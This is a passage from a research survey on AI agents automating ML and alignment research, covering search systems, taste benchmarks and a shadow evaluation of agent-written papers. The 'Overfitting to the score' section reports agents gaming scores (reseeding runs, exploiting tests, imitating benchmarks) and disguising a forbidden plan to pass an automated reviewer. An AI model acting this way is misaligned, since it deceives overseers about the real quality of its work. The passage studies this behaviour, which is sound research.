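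People chose the tasks, wrote background notes and gave each agent a speciality, such as architecture or the optimizer. After launch, nobody selected ideas or repaired failed runs. Each agent read a record of earlier trials, wrote down a hypothesis, edited the code and submitted it to an evaluator it could not change. Of the 1,197 trials, 45 improved the score, 592 ran properly without improving it, and 560 crashed or broke a limit. The Parameter Golf and NanoChat searches each took at most 2,400 hours of H100 time, or about $4,800 at the $2 an hour used earlier.

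Much of the 38.7% gain on NanoChat, the most striking figure, came from more training. An agent noticed that the program's mixture of short-range and full attention used a slow routine on these chips. Switching every layer to full attention allowed a faster routine. Later agents used the saved time to train on more text and raised the ratio of text to model size from 12 to 130. That is about eleven times the computation by the 6ND rule. The score combines removing waste, which counts as algorithmic progress, with training a model for longer, which does not.

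Parameter Golf is a better example of an agent building on a failed trial. One trial added a term to the loss that the model uses when it adapts to text during evaluation. The score improved, but the submission was 2,056 bytes over the size limit. A later agent made the idea fit by freeing space elsewhere in the file. The final recipe also includes changes to the attention layers and to how the program compresses weights. Ning and colleagues conclude that the agents combined, transferred and repaired known techniques but invented nothing on the scale of the transformer.

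Some systems apply the same approach to many methods. *AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports improving on 105 methods from recent conference papers by nearly 10% on average, in about five hours each. A method usually has room for improvement on its own benchmark, because its inventors stopped tuning at some point. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang and colleagues, 2021) found that most of the transformer changes it retested did not help in a different codebase, and machine-made improvements to published methods may well fail to carry over in the same way.

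### Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic has tested whether agents can invent training methods for alignment, the problem of making models behave as people intend. These methods don't make pretraining more efficient, but the search for them follows the same steps as a search for more efficient pretraining, which are proposing an idea, training a model and checking its score.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. Many of the weak labels are wrong, so the strong model has to learn the task without copying the errors. A method's score is the share it recovers of the performance gap between the weak model and the strong model trained on true labels. If the weak model gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model gets 80% when trained on true labels and 70% when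 trained on weak labels, the score is 0.5.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel for five days, reached 0.97. They used 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000, including the computation. The agents worked in separate workspaces and shared results through a forum. People gave each agent a vague starting direction, such as reweighting the data, and left the rest to the agents.

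The setup favoured the agents, because the two people only tuned existing methods and spent far fewer hours. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so part of the 0.97 may come from fitting that particular test. The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 is still too large to dismiss.

The methods transferred only partly. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, with the coding score about double the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. Anthropic also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no significant gain. That method estimates how reliable the weak label is for each example, then uses Bayes' rule to combine the label with the strong model's prediction. Wen and colleagues found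 that the predictions on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. They tried only one simple way of getting those predictions, so a better version might work.

The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), tested transfer more thoroughly. In it, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to two days. They had to raise scores on several benchmarks without a significant loss of general ability. They could train a small open model for about 30 minutes per method, but could not copy answers from a stronger model.

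Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed from 26% (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. All ten beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times as large, though none of these had more than 14 billion parameters. These results are the best evidence so far that agents can find post-training methods that work beyond the test they were optimizing.

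For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the agents tried about 150 methods for each behaviour, while the researchers could not see results and revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest.

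In a more informative experiment, they compared 30 searches that started from the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so human judgement about where to start added nothing measurable, at least for problems with good benchmarks and half-hour experiments. Anthropic suggests that many cheap experiments may make up for a lack of research taste, and this result supports that under those conditions.

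In a final trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the model trained on its best dataset, which had only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The early version had already received some alignment training, but this test was more realistic than the one on Sonnet 4, and the result was much better.

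### Which parts of a search matter

These systems differ in so many ways that comparing their results reveals little about why they work. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) removed one part at a time from a research agent and tested each version on 30 competitions from Kaggle, a site that hosts contests in building predictive models. The figures below are average positions on the human leaderboard, where 100 is first place and 0 is last.

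| Version of the agent | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, on eight chips | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Writes each solution in one go, without running and debugging it | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| Doesn't build on earlier solutions | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Complete, on one chip | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Reports its own scores | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Complete, with a newer language model | 81.5 | 83.1 |

Reliable scoring mattered most. When agents measured their own success, a lucky split of the data or a bug could make a poor solution look excellent, and later attempts built on it. These agents gained nothing from two extra days, whereas the agent scored on fixed, hidden test data kept improving. Earlier researchers had blamed similar stagnation on overfitting, but Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute most of it to noisy evaluation.

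Automated search also benefits from memory of earlier attempts. Separate attempts on eight chips levelled off at about the score that one chip reached when its attempts built on earlier ones. In 200 Parameter Golf trials, Ning and colleagues' specialist agents found 16 improvements with a shared record of earlier attempts and 3 without it. Agents without the record kept making the same mistake, and 61.5% of their trials ran over the evaluation time limit, compared with 19% for agents with the record.

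The search strategy seems to matter less. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six strategies on 18 machine learning tasks, using the same language model and code editor. Autoresearch's simple rule of keeping any change that helps had an average improvement of 0.192, compared with 0.193 for an elaborate system that explores a tree of ideas in four stages. The simple rule worked well when many small changes helped, but got stuck when few did. An agent that began with the simple rule and branched out once progress stopped beat all six. Using more text or time had no clear relationship with success.

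Evidence on whether diverse ideas improve performance is mixed. The weak-to-strong agents made much less progress without separate starting directions, because they all settled on similar methods. But neither Zou and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues found an association between diversity and performance. Separate directions may help mainly by stopping parallel agents from repeating one another's work.

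Human guidance can help or harm agents, depending on what it covers. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tested tools and rules for preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping records. This raised a GPT-5.4 agent's score on a benchmark of post-training small models from 23.21 to 26.94. The official post-trained versions of the same models score 51.14, although their developers weren't limited to ten hours on one chip, as the agents were. In the weak-to-strong study, a fixed sequence of steps for thinking and planning made the agents perform worse. It seems more useful to give agents reliable tools than to tell them how to do research.

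### Overfitting to the score

An agent can raise a score without improving the model. This can happen even when the agent doesn't cheat, because the highest of many noisy measurements is probably too high. Suppose 150 methods are equally good, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the method with the highest score will appear to be about 8 points better than it is. Testing that method on fresh data removes this bias, but only if the researchers don't also use the fresh data to choose the winner.

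Several of the final gains in Parameter Golf were tiny. The error fell from 1.072251 to 1.072246 and then to 1.072210. The system accepted each run that beat the previous best, and repeated runs might show that some of these improvements were luck. The overall fall of 0.0088 is much larger, so luck is unlikely to explain all of it.

Agents also learn to exploit the score deliberately. In the weak-to-strong study, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and chose that answer. On coding problems, an agent ran the programs against tests to find out which were correct. Others resubmitted methods with different random seeds until they got a lucky result. The researchers disqualified the shortcuts they detected. They also tried limiting submissions, but only a limit of about ten over hundreds of hours stopped the behaviour.

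Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method hoping for a better score, and one such run reached the top three. Other agents wrote training data that imitated the benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past an automated reviewer. The monitor caught no cheating in the methods reported as final results. However, these agents did not try very hard to hide their cheating, and one that tried harder might have evaded the monitor.

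A method can also score well and still damage the model. In the August study, the best methods lowered the models' ability to follow precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods passed the check on general ability because the test was too small to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. The agents had broken no rule, but a company might reject a less deceptive model that had become noticeably worse at following instructions.

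Better tests reduce these problems. Agents that had to improve several benchmarks at once found methods that generalized, unlike agents that optimized only one. Hidden data and a separate evaluator also help. But somebody has to design the tests and check that they measure the right thing, so automating the search moves some of the human work into evaluation.

### How new the discoveries are

Most of these discoveries are tuning or recombination, though the boundaries are not exact.

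| Kind of discovery | Examples |
|---|---|
| Tuning and engineering | AlphaEvolve's block sizes, most of autoresearch's changes, the training-code speedups, the CIFAR-10 recipe |
| Recombination or transfer of known ideas | Most architecture search, squared activations, Lion, the Parameter Golf recipe, most of the alignment methods |
| Possibly a new principle | DiscoRL's learned predictions, a few weak-to-strong methods |

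The agents in the August study stayed especially close to the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a known approach. When the researchers added a judge that rejected unoriginal proposals, the methods became more novel and matched or beat the earlier benchmark scores. On the separate audit, the more novel method did much better for power seeking but worse for sycophancy, so more novel methods are not reliably better.

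A few of the weak-to-strong methods surprised the researchers. One, called Overlap Density, keeps the training examples whose weak labels fit the strong model's internal grouping of the data. It recovered 0.75 of the gap. Wen and colleagues describe the method as "alien", although it uses standard statistical tools. It would count as a new principle if people could use the idea elsewhere.

Recombination is valuable, since humans make much of their progress this way. Muon combined a matrix that researchers had used in 2015 with an existing way to compute it. The transformer relied on attention, residual connections and normalization, all of which already existed. Tuning can also produce large gains, as it did when the Chinchilla correction changed only the ratio of training tokens to parameters.

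No automated search described here has found anything close to the 352x gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the transformer. This may be partly because the searches usually start from a well-tuned program, test each change for minutes or hours, and keep it only if the score improves immediately. A radically different architecture would start with the wrong learning rate, slow code and settings tuned for the old one. It would probably score worse on its first test, and a system like autoresearch would discard it.

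## How well models choose and interpret experiments

A researcher with good judgement should be less likely than an automated search to drop a promising idea after one bad test, or to keep a useless change that scored well by luck. In 2026 several groups tested whether models have this judgement. One model did better than the best human experts on one test, while models almost as strong did little better than chance on another. Models generally do well when they have a fixed problem and a score they can check often, and worse when they must rely on foresight.

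### Experiments on a fixed problem

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the choice of experiments from the coding by splitting the work between two agents. The Researcher, which can be a model or a human expert, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it on one H100 chip and reports the results. The Researcher never sees the code, and the Coder may not interpret the results or suggest what to try next. The outcome should therefore depend mainly on which experiments the Researcher chooses and what it learns from them.

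The eight tasks include choosing pretraining data, training language models and fine-tuning them. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published a similar one outside the test. In it, the Researcher picks 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages, and the Coder trains a model of 33.5 million parameters on the selection. The score is the average loss across the languages. The web text has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu, so the Researcher has to decide which pages to throw out and how often to repeat the Zulu pages.

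Each run gets 40 hours of chip time. For the human comparison, 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford attempted the tasks, with at least two experts on each. The best attempt on each task became the human standard. The experts were paid for 4 to 16 hours of reading about the field before they started, and they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

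Jaffe and Sherburn's main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how much chip time two Researchers need to reach the same score. They use the final score of whichever Researcher did worse. Suppose the best expert finishes at a score of 1.0 after 40 hours of chip time, and a model passes 1.0 after 16 hours. The model's multiplier is 40/16 = 2.5x. On another task, the model finishes at 0.8 after 40 hours, and the expert passed 0.8 after 10 hours, so the model's multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25x. Jaffe and Sherburn combine multipliers across tasks with a geometric mean, which for these two tasks is √(2.5 × 0.25) ≈ 0.79x. For models much older or newer than Opus 4.8, they use another model as the reference and convert the result into human units.

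They tested 20 models. These are some of the results, with each model at its highest or a high reasoning setting:

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score relative to the best expert |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30x (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72x (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60x (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29x (0.69 to 2.33) | 1.11 |
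| Best expert on each task | 1x | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84x (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28x (0.16 to 0.54) | 0.70 |
| o1 | 0.07x (0.03 to 0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03x (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 |

Of the models in the table, only Opus 5.5 has a statistically clear lead over the experts. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude between them.

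The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage in one respect, since it measures the average of six runs against the best human attempt. The experts were hampered by having to describe each experiment in enough detail for the Coder. An automatic monitor rejected 5.6 of their descriptions per run, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. These rejections used no chip time, so they probably did little harm. A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including chip time, while an expert's run cost $9,123.

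Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any single model's figure. The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). But the final score relative to the expert, which ignores how much chip time a run needed, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration.

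The two measures can rise at such different rates because later improvements are harder to get. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, the final score rose by about 13%, while the multiplier rose 2.7-fold. If an expert needs the last 20 hours of a run to improve a score from 0.95 to 1.0, a model that finishes at 0.95 gets a multiplier of 0.5x and one that finishes at 1.0 gets 1x. The trend in the multiplier is the relevant one for a laboratory that is short of compute, but it does not mean that models now find results twice as good every three months.

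### How the models work, and where they fall short

The transcripts suggest that even the strong models interpret results less carefully than the best experts. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, and seldom stopped an experiment early for any reason other than a bug. The experts usually changed one thing at a time. They proposed about 49 experiments per run and cancelled 5.4, while Fable 5.1 proposed 24 and cancelled 0.6.

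More thinking seems to help. Opus 5's multiplier rose from 0.58x at low reasoning effort to 1.29x at the maximum. In another version, Opus 5 could not idle between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It began to write down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping a run. It also used compute about 1.4 times as efficiently as before, although the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is consistent with no improvement.

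The models' results did not require new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model with web access classify 540 of the models' final submissions by how much of each already existed in the literature. Most submissions by weak models tuned a known recipe, and most by strong models combined known components. Some changed the structure of a component, but none had an essential part that was new. A check of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs found no inventions either. The human submissions were similar, with 20% tuning a recipe, 72% combining components and 8% modifying a component. Forty hours on one chip is probably too little for anyone to invent something, so the test can't show that people are better at it.

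A bigger limitation is that the tasks provide a clean score. A Researcher can see how each submission does on validation data that closely resembles the hidden test data, and scoring typically takes less than ten minutes. To find out how much this helps, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score and the validation data on four tasks and told the models only that a hidden score existed. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12x to 0.54x, and the much weaker Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14x to 0.057x. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the experts could still see their scores. Even so, it is the most direct evidence available on how models do when they must decide for themselves what counts as progress.

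Both models sensibly built their own tests to estimate the hidden score. Opus 5, the newer model, often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of the training data, and results on that part often predicted the hidden score poorly. Opus 5 was visibly better at building a good measure of progress, which is part of a researcher's job.

Separating the Researcher and Coder doesn't seem to distort the results much. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs itself, its multiplier was 0.80x instead of 0.84x.

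Jaffe and Sherburn also used their trend in two forecasting models. One is the economic model by Cunningham and colleagues, which had left out taste. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI raises research effort by about 9% per point of general capability, less than the 15% needed for progress to sustain itself. On TasteVal, the multiplier has recently doubled every 4.6 points, so each point makes experimental compute go about 16% further (2^(1/4.6) ≈ 1.16). With this added, progress sustains itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the return to better researchers, provided AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

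The other is the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI will far surpass people. The new estimate raises that model's chance that improvements in taste alone would keep progress accelerating, from 51% to 88%. Both calculations assume that taste improves as fast in frontier research as on these eight tasks. The AI Futures calculation also assumes that the ability to choose problems, which TasteVal doesn't measure, improves at the same rate. Jaffe and Sherburn call both calculations naive extrapolations, which seems right.

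### Predicting a result before the run

A Researcher that could predict results would not need to run most experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this with 1,173 experiments from their own runs. Models read each experiment's description and the earlier scores from the same run, then predicted its score. Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the typical change in score from one experiment to the next. Repeating the last score gives an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because training and scoring are partly random. The best models are about halfway between these figures, and on the current trend they would close 90% of the gap around October 2030.

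*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) reports that five frontier models predicted the direction of a change more reliably than its size, and that all of them underestimated large changes. They were also fairly poor at identifying which ideas would have a large effect, though they were no more optimistic about their own ideas than about others' ideas. Such a model could remove many bad ideas from a list but might rank a rare, large improvement among the ordinary ones.

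Even imperfect predictions can save a lot of compute. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues added a selection step to a research agent that had 24 hours on one chip for each of 20 machine learning tasks (*AI Research Preference Models*, 2026). At each step, the agent used Qwen3.6-27B, a small open model with no special training, to write 15 candidate programs instead of one. The same model then compared the candidates in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran only the winner.

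Foster and colleagues scored the agents on a scale where 0 is the worst result of any agent and 1 is the best published result:

| How the agent chose | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| By reading the candidates and earlier results | 0.711 |
| By also running small pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| By running every candidate, with the extra runs free | 0.748 |

Reading alone therefore captured about 40% of the possible gain, and pilots raised this to about 70%. Both selective agents matched the unselective agent's 24-hour result in roughly 15 hours, so selection made the compute about 1.6 times as productive. The agent that ran pilots was slower at first because they used up part of its 24 hours. The result is encouraging for automation, since the model was small and had not been trained for the task, but choosing the best of 15 variants of a program requires only a narrow form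 of research taste.

Developers can also train models specifically to make such predictions. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) is about models that predict which of two published ideas does better on a benchmark. A model that ranks published ideas well may still be poor at rejecting the much larger number of ideas that fail.

### Judging proposals

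Researchers often have to choose between proposals without scores to compare. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested whether models can make such choices, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. For each pair, a model had to say which proposal experienced researchers preferred. Other researchers picked the preferred proposal about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 picked it 60% of the time, and the other models were close to chance.

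Finding pairs of proposals on which humans agreed took a lot of work. Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, and at first one researcher's preference predicted another's only 53% of the time. The researchers then met in twos to discuss their disagreements, some of which arose because one of them had misread the text, and revised their scores. Agreement rose to 68% among judgements that a researcher held with strong confidence after the discussion. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals with such confident judgements and a difference of at least two points on a five-point scale.

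The 77% is therefore what people achieve on the clearest cases. Counting only pairs where the same second researcher scored both proposals gives 83%, but that leaves just 50 of the 92 pairs. With so few pairs, each model's figure is also uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

Some of the models' errors look fixable. Each proposal answered a question, such as how to test defences against new kinds of attack. Baig and colleagues told the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did anyway. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but apparently did worse than chance on the 18 pairs that shared a question. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25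 percentage points. More reasoning raised Fable 5's accuracy from 48% to 60%, but most other models gained little from it.

Showing the models examples of researchers' preferences helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Opus 5. In their explanations, models often relied on shortcuts, such as noting which techniques a particular researcher liked. These shortcuts can raise a model's agreement with the researcher without making it better at recognizing good research.

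Researchers' own judgements of ideas may be wrong. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well such judgements hold up once the ideas are carried out. They randomly assigned each of 43 ideas for language-processing research to a researcher. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours doing the experiments and writing a short paper. Neither they nor the reviewers who scored the finished work knew where the ideas came from.

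| | Human ideas | Model ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effectiveness, from the proposal (out of 10) | 4.83 | 6.00 |
| Effectiveness, from the finished work | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall score, from the proposal | 4.60 | 5.38 |
| Overall score, from the finished work | 3.97 | 3.41 |

Si and colleagues compared a model's research ideas with human ones. The model's ideas scored higher before anyone tried them, but lost that lead afterward because their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas' final lead is less certain, since it is not statistically significant when each idea counts once. The study also used an old model, and newer models may have better ideas.

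The reviewers' mistake matters more for judging the newer tests. Experts who read only the proposals had clearly preferred the model's ideas, but in most comparisons their scores correlated only weakly with the later ones. A model that agreed perfectly with those experts would have made the same mistake. TASTE could therefore underestimate a model whose judgement is better than the researchers', or overestimate one that has learned their prejudices.

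### Proposing experiments and ranking them

In TASTE and the selection test by Foster and colleagues, the options already exist. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had the models propose experiments themselves. Six models read seven recent language-processing papers and their code. For each paper, each model worked once alone and once as a small team of copies, proposing five experiments that needed few resources each time. It set a threshold for each experiment, estimated the chance that the result would pass, and ranked the five by how much they were worth pursuing. Another agent then ran every experiment, regardless of rank.

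Three models judged the results of 415 experiments and considered 194 of the experiments sound and valuable, with no close match in earlier work. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that few researchers would have thought of. Most of the others were natural next steps. On one paper about generating text faster, the four larger models always began with the same check of an argument in the appendix, whether they worked alone or as a team.

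GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol produced two thirds of the experiments that reviewers judged non-obvious and beyond the scope of the paper. They also set stricter thresholds, and 25% of their sound experiments met them, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. A low pass rate can be a good sign, because an experiment that is certain to succeed provides no new information. The reviewers found that half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold still provided useful evidence, usually against the hypothesis.

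The models were less good at choosing among their own proposals. The experiment a model ranked first was the one the judges valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment the model had written first did about as well. The model's ranking was better by only 3 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 15. Models tended to write the most obvious experiment first and then rank it first, so ranking may add very little.

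Kanke measured the agents' forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event occurs and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The agents averaged 0.192, better than the 0.240 from always forecasting the pass rate on the other papers. But a fresh copy of the same model did about as well after seeing only the paper and the five descriptions, so the original agent's extra reading and searching had not measurably improved its forecasts.

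These findings depend heavily on model judges. No human rated the experiments, and two of the three judges were also models under test. Both the judges and the agents ranked obvious experiments higher, and an agent's ranking agreed more with those of models from the same company. If models from one company share preferences, a panel of models may favor rankings that reflect them. The agents also knew that all five experiments would run, so they had little reason to order them carefully.

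### Choosing directions and approaches

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models choose what to work on, using later research as the standard. It gave agents the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas, including machine learning systems and code generation, and compared the more than 90,000 proposals they produced with papers that people published in 2026.

A language model split each idea into parts, including its problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and checked how many parts of each human paper appeared in similar proposals. Rare matches counted for more. Zhong and colleagues measured how well the 2026 papers matched one another and called this the human level. The agents reached about 26% of that level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. Making the sets of proposals as large as the sets of human papers narrowed the gap only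 a little.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the agents find the right directions but fail to turn them into the right approaches. This is partly right. In one area, agents that could read one another's proposals covered nearly all the tasks and methods that people worked on, but only about half of the combinations of task and method. However, the agents also often missed the specific problem. In machine learning systems, 28% of human papers shared a problem with another human paper. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash worked from assigned topics, its proposals shared a problem with only 1.8% of the human papers and an approach with 0.1%.

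Some models use only some of their components for each token and lose time fetching the ones they need. In one paper, human researchers addressed this by training the model to reuse components it had recently used. An agent instead proposed predicting which components would be needed and fetching them in advance. Its proposal counts as a miss because it differs from the paper's method, although it might work just as well.

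Matching human papers is evidently a poor measure of quality by itself. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas but got the lowest marks from human reviewers, perhaps because vague proposals are easier to match. The reviewers' marks are better evidence. Eleven reviewers read 192 documents without being told which came from people, and gave the human papers 71 out of 100 for expected success and the proposals 50. The difference for presentation was much smaller. Proposals unlike any human paper scored lowest, so most of them were probably not good ideas that people had overlooked. But the reviewers recognized 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, which may have influenced their marks, and they were predicting success without any experiments. Most of the six models were also small or cheap, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models.

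Two other tests found that models often choose differently from people. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) asked eight models which direction to pursue after a given piece of research. The models sometimes consistently rejected the direction the researchers recommended, and sometimes changed their choice when the options were reordered. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested 14 models at points in long tasks where an agent had to choose how to continue. Average accuracy was about 51% on both kinds of research choice, 58% on one kind of engineering choice and 36% on the other, so research choices were not always harder.

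### Training models on researchers' choices

Developers could try to close these gaps by training on human preferences. In *TIGER* (2026), each researcher rates a set of ideas, and a separate reward model learns to predict that person's ratings. The idea generator then learns to produce ideas that the reward model scores highly. *TIGER* also describes earlier work by Tong and colleagues, who trained a judge on which papers attract more citations and used it as a reward model.

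Training a model on one person's ratings avoids disagreement between researchers, but the model also learns that person's mistakes. Citation counts combine many people's opinions, though they also tend to be higher for fashionable subjects and famous laboratories. Neither ratings nor citations directly measure whether a method lowers the loss.

Training models on the results of experiments would avoid this. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists, among the open questions from Si and colleagues' study, whether models could learn to predict those results and whether the predictions could then serve as a reward in place of running the experiments. Tests like TasteVal already produce suitable data because each run pairs descriptions of experiments with measured scores, but they only cover small experiments.

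### Why the results disagree

The tests of "taste" measure quite different abilities, and they differ in what information the model gets and who decides whether it was right.

| Study | Part of taste | Feedback during the work | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Designing experiments and learning from them | A score after each submission | Measured results |
| Foster and colleagues | Choosing which program to run | Scores of earlier programs | Measured results |
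| Baig and colleagues | Judging proposals | None | Human opinion |
| Si and colleagues | Having ideas that work | None | Human reviews before and after the experiments |
| Kanke | Proposing, forecasting and ranking experiments | None | Measured results for forecasts, model judges for value |
| Zhong and colleagues | Choosing problems and approaches | None | Later papers and human reviews |

Feedback probably explains much of the disagreement. Opus 5 roughly matched the best experts on TasteVal, where it could run two dozen experiments and see the scores, but it was near chance at guessing which safety proposals researchers preferred. An agent with quick feedback can begin with a mediocre idea and improve it. Success on TasteVal therefore shows that a model learns efficiently from results, but it is weaker evidence that the model could have picked the right experiment at the start. A laboratory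 can use this ability to learn from results wherever small experiments are informative.

Testing ideas against measured results can expose a bad idea that experts like, as Si and colleagues found, while judging them by opinions or later papers rewards agreement with the field. The transformer might well have scored badly on a test like IdeaTaste in 2017, because few other papers at the time proposed a language model without recurrence. Low scores on such tests are therefore weaker evidence against automation than low scores against measured results would be.

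None of these studies measures whether a model can choose a problem that turns out to be important years later, or tell when to abandon a line of work after months of poor results. They also don't test whether it can recognize which gains from small runs will hold in a model a thousand times as large. That last ability may be the most valuable for algorithmic progress, and testing it would require records of large training runs that only a few companies have.

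Testing how models spend a limited budget would be easier. Kanke suggests giving an agent and human researchers the same fixed budget to divide among their own experiments, and letting the agent change its plans after the first results. Because the budget is limited, an experiment ranked last might never be run.

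## Whole research projects and work inside the laboratories

Running a whole research project requires choosing experiments, interpreting them and deciding when to give up, usually without a score to check along the way. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, then asked the researchers who wrote them to grade the results. The agents could not find the answers online or remember them from training, and the graders had already spent months on the same questions.

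### Two unpublished papers

Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was given, as when a hospital uses a model that was given only another hospital's records. The researchers who wrote the papers also wrote the questions for the agents, without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set budgets large enough for the agents to answer them.

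Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 inside OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a model use tools and start subagents. Each agent had $3,000 to spend on model use, separate credits for chips, and full web access. It could send drafts to a subagent that acted as a conference referee and to three outside AI reviewing tools. People stepped in three times: to work around a software bug, to extend the deadline from five days to six, and to ask for clearer writing.

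The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 and the tables paper a 1. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who graded the first, called its experiments and methods "bizarre". In the second, the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto called this main inference "a huge leap".

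However, the agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments without help, and when four rented machines kept crashing, the agent on the tables project traced the fault to a missing directory and fixed it. When Kirgis and colleagues asked their collaborators for predictions beforehand, 9 of the 11 who answered on this point expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

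Both graders also thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and close to the ones they had started with themselves. The personas agent even produced a minor finding of interest, that training a model on only the style of harmful answers did not make it misbehave more widely. The agents had trouble later, when their first ideas did not work.

### Where the projects went wrong

The researchers spent over a hundred hours on the logs, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They identified five recurring failures.

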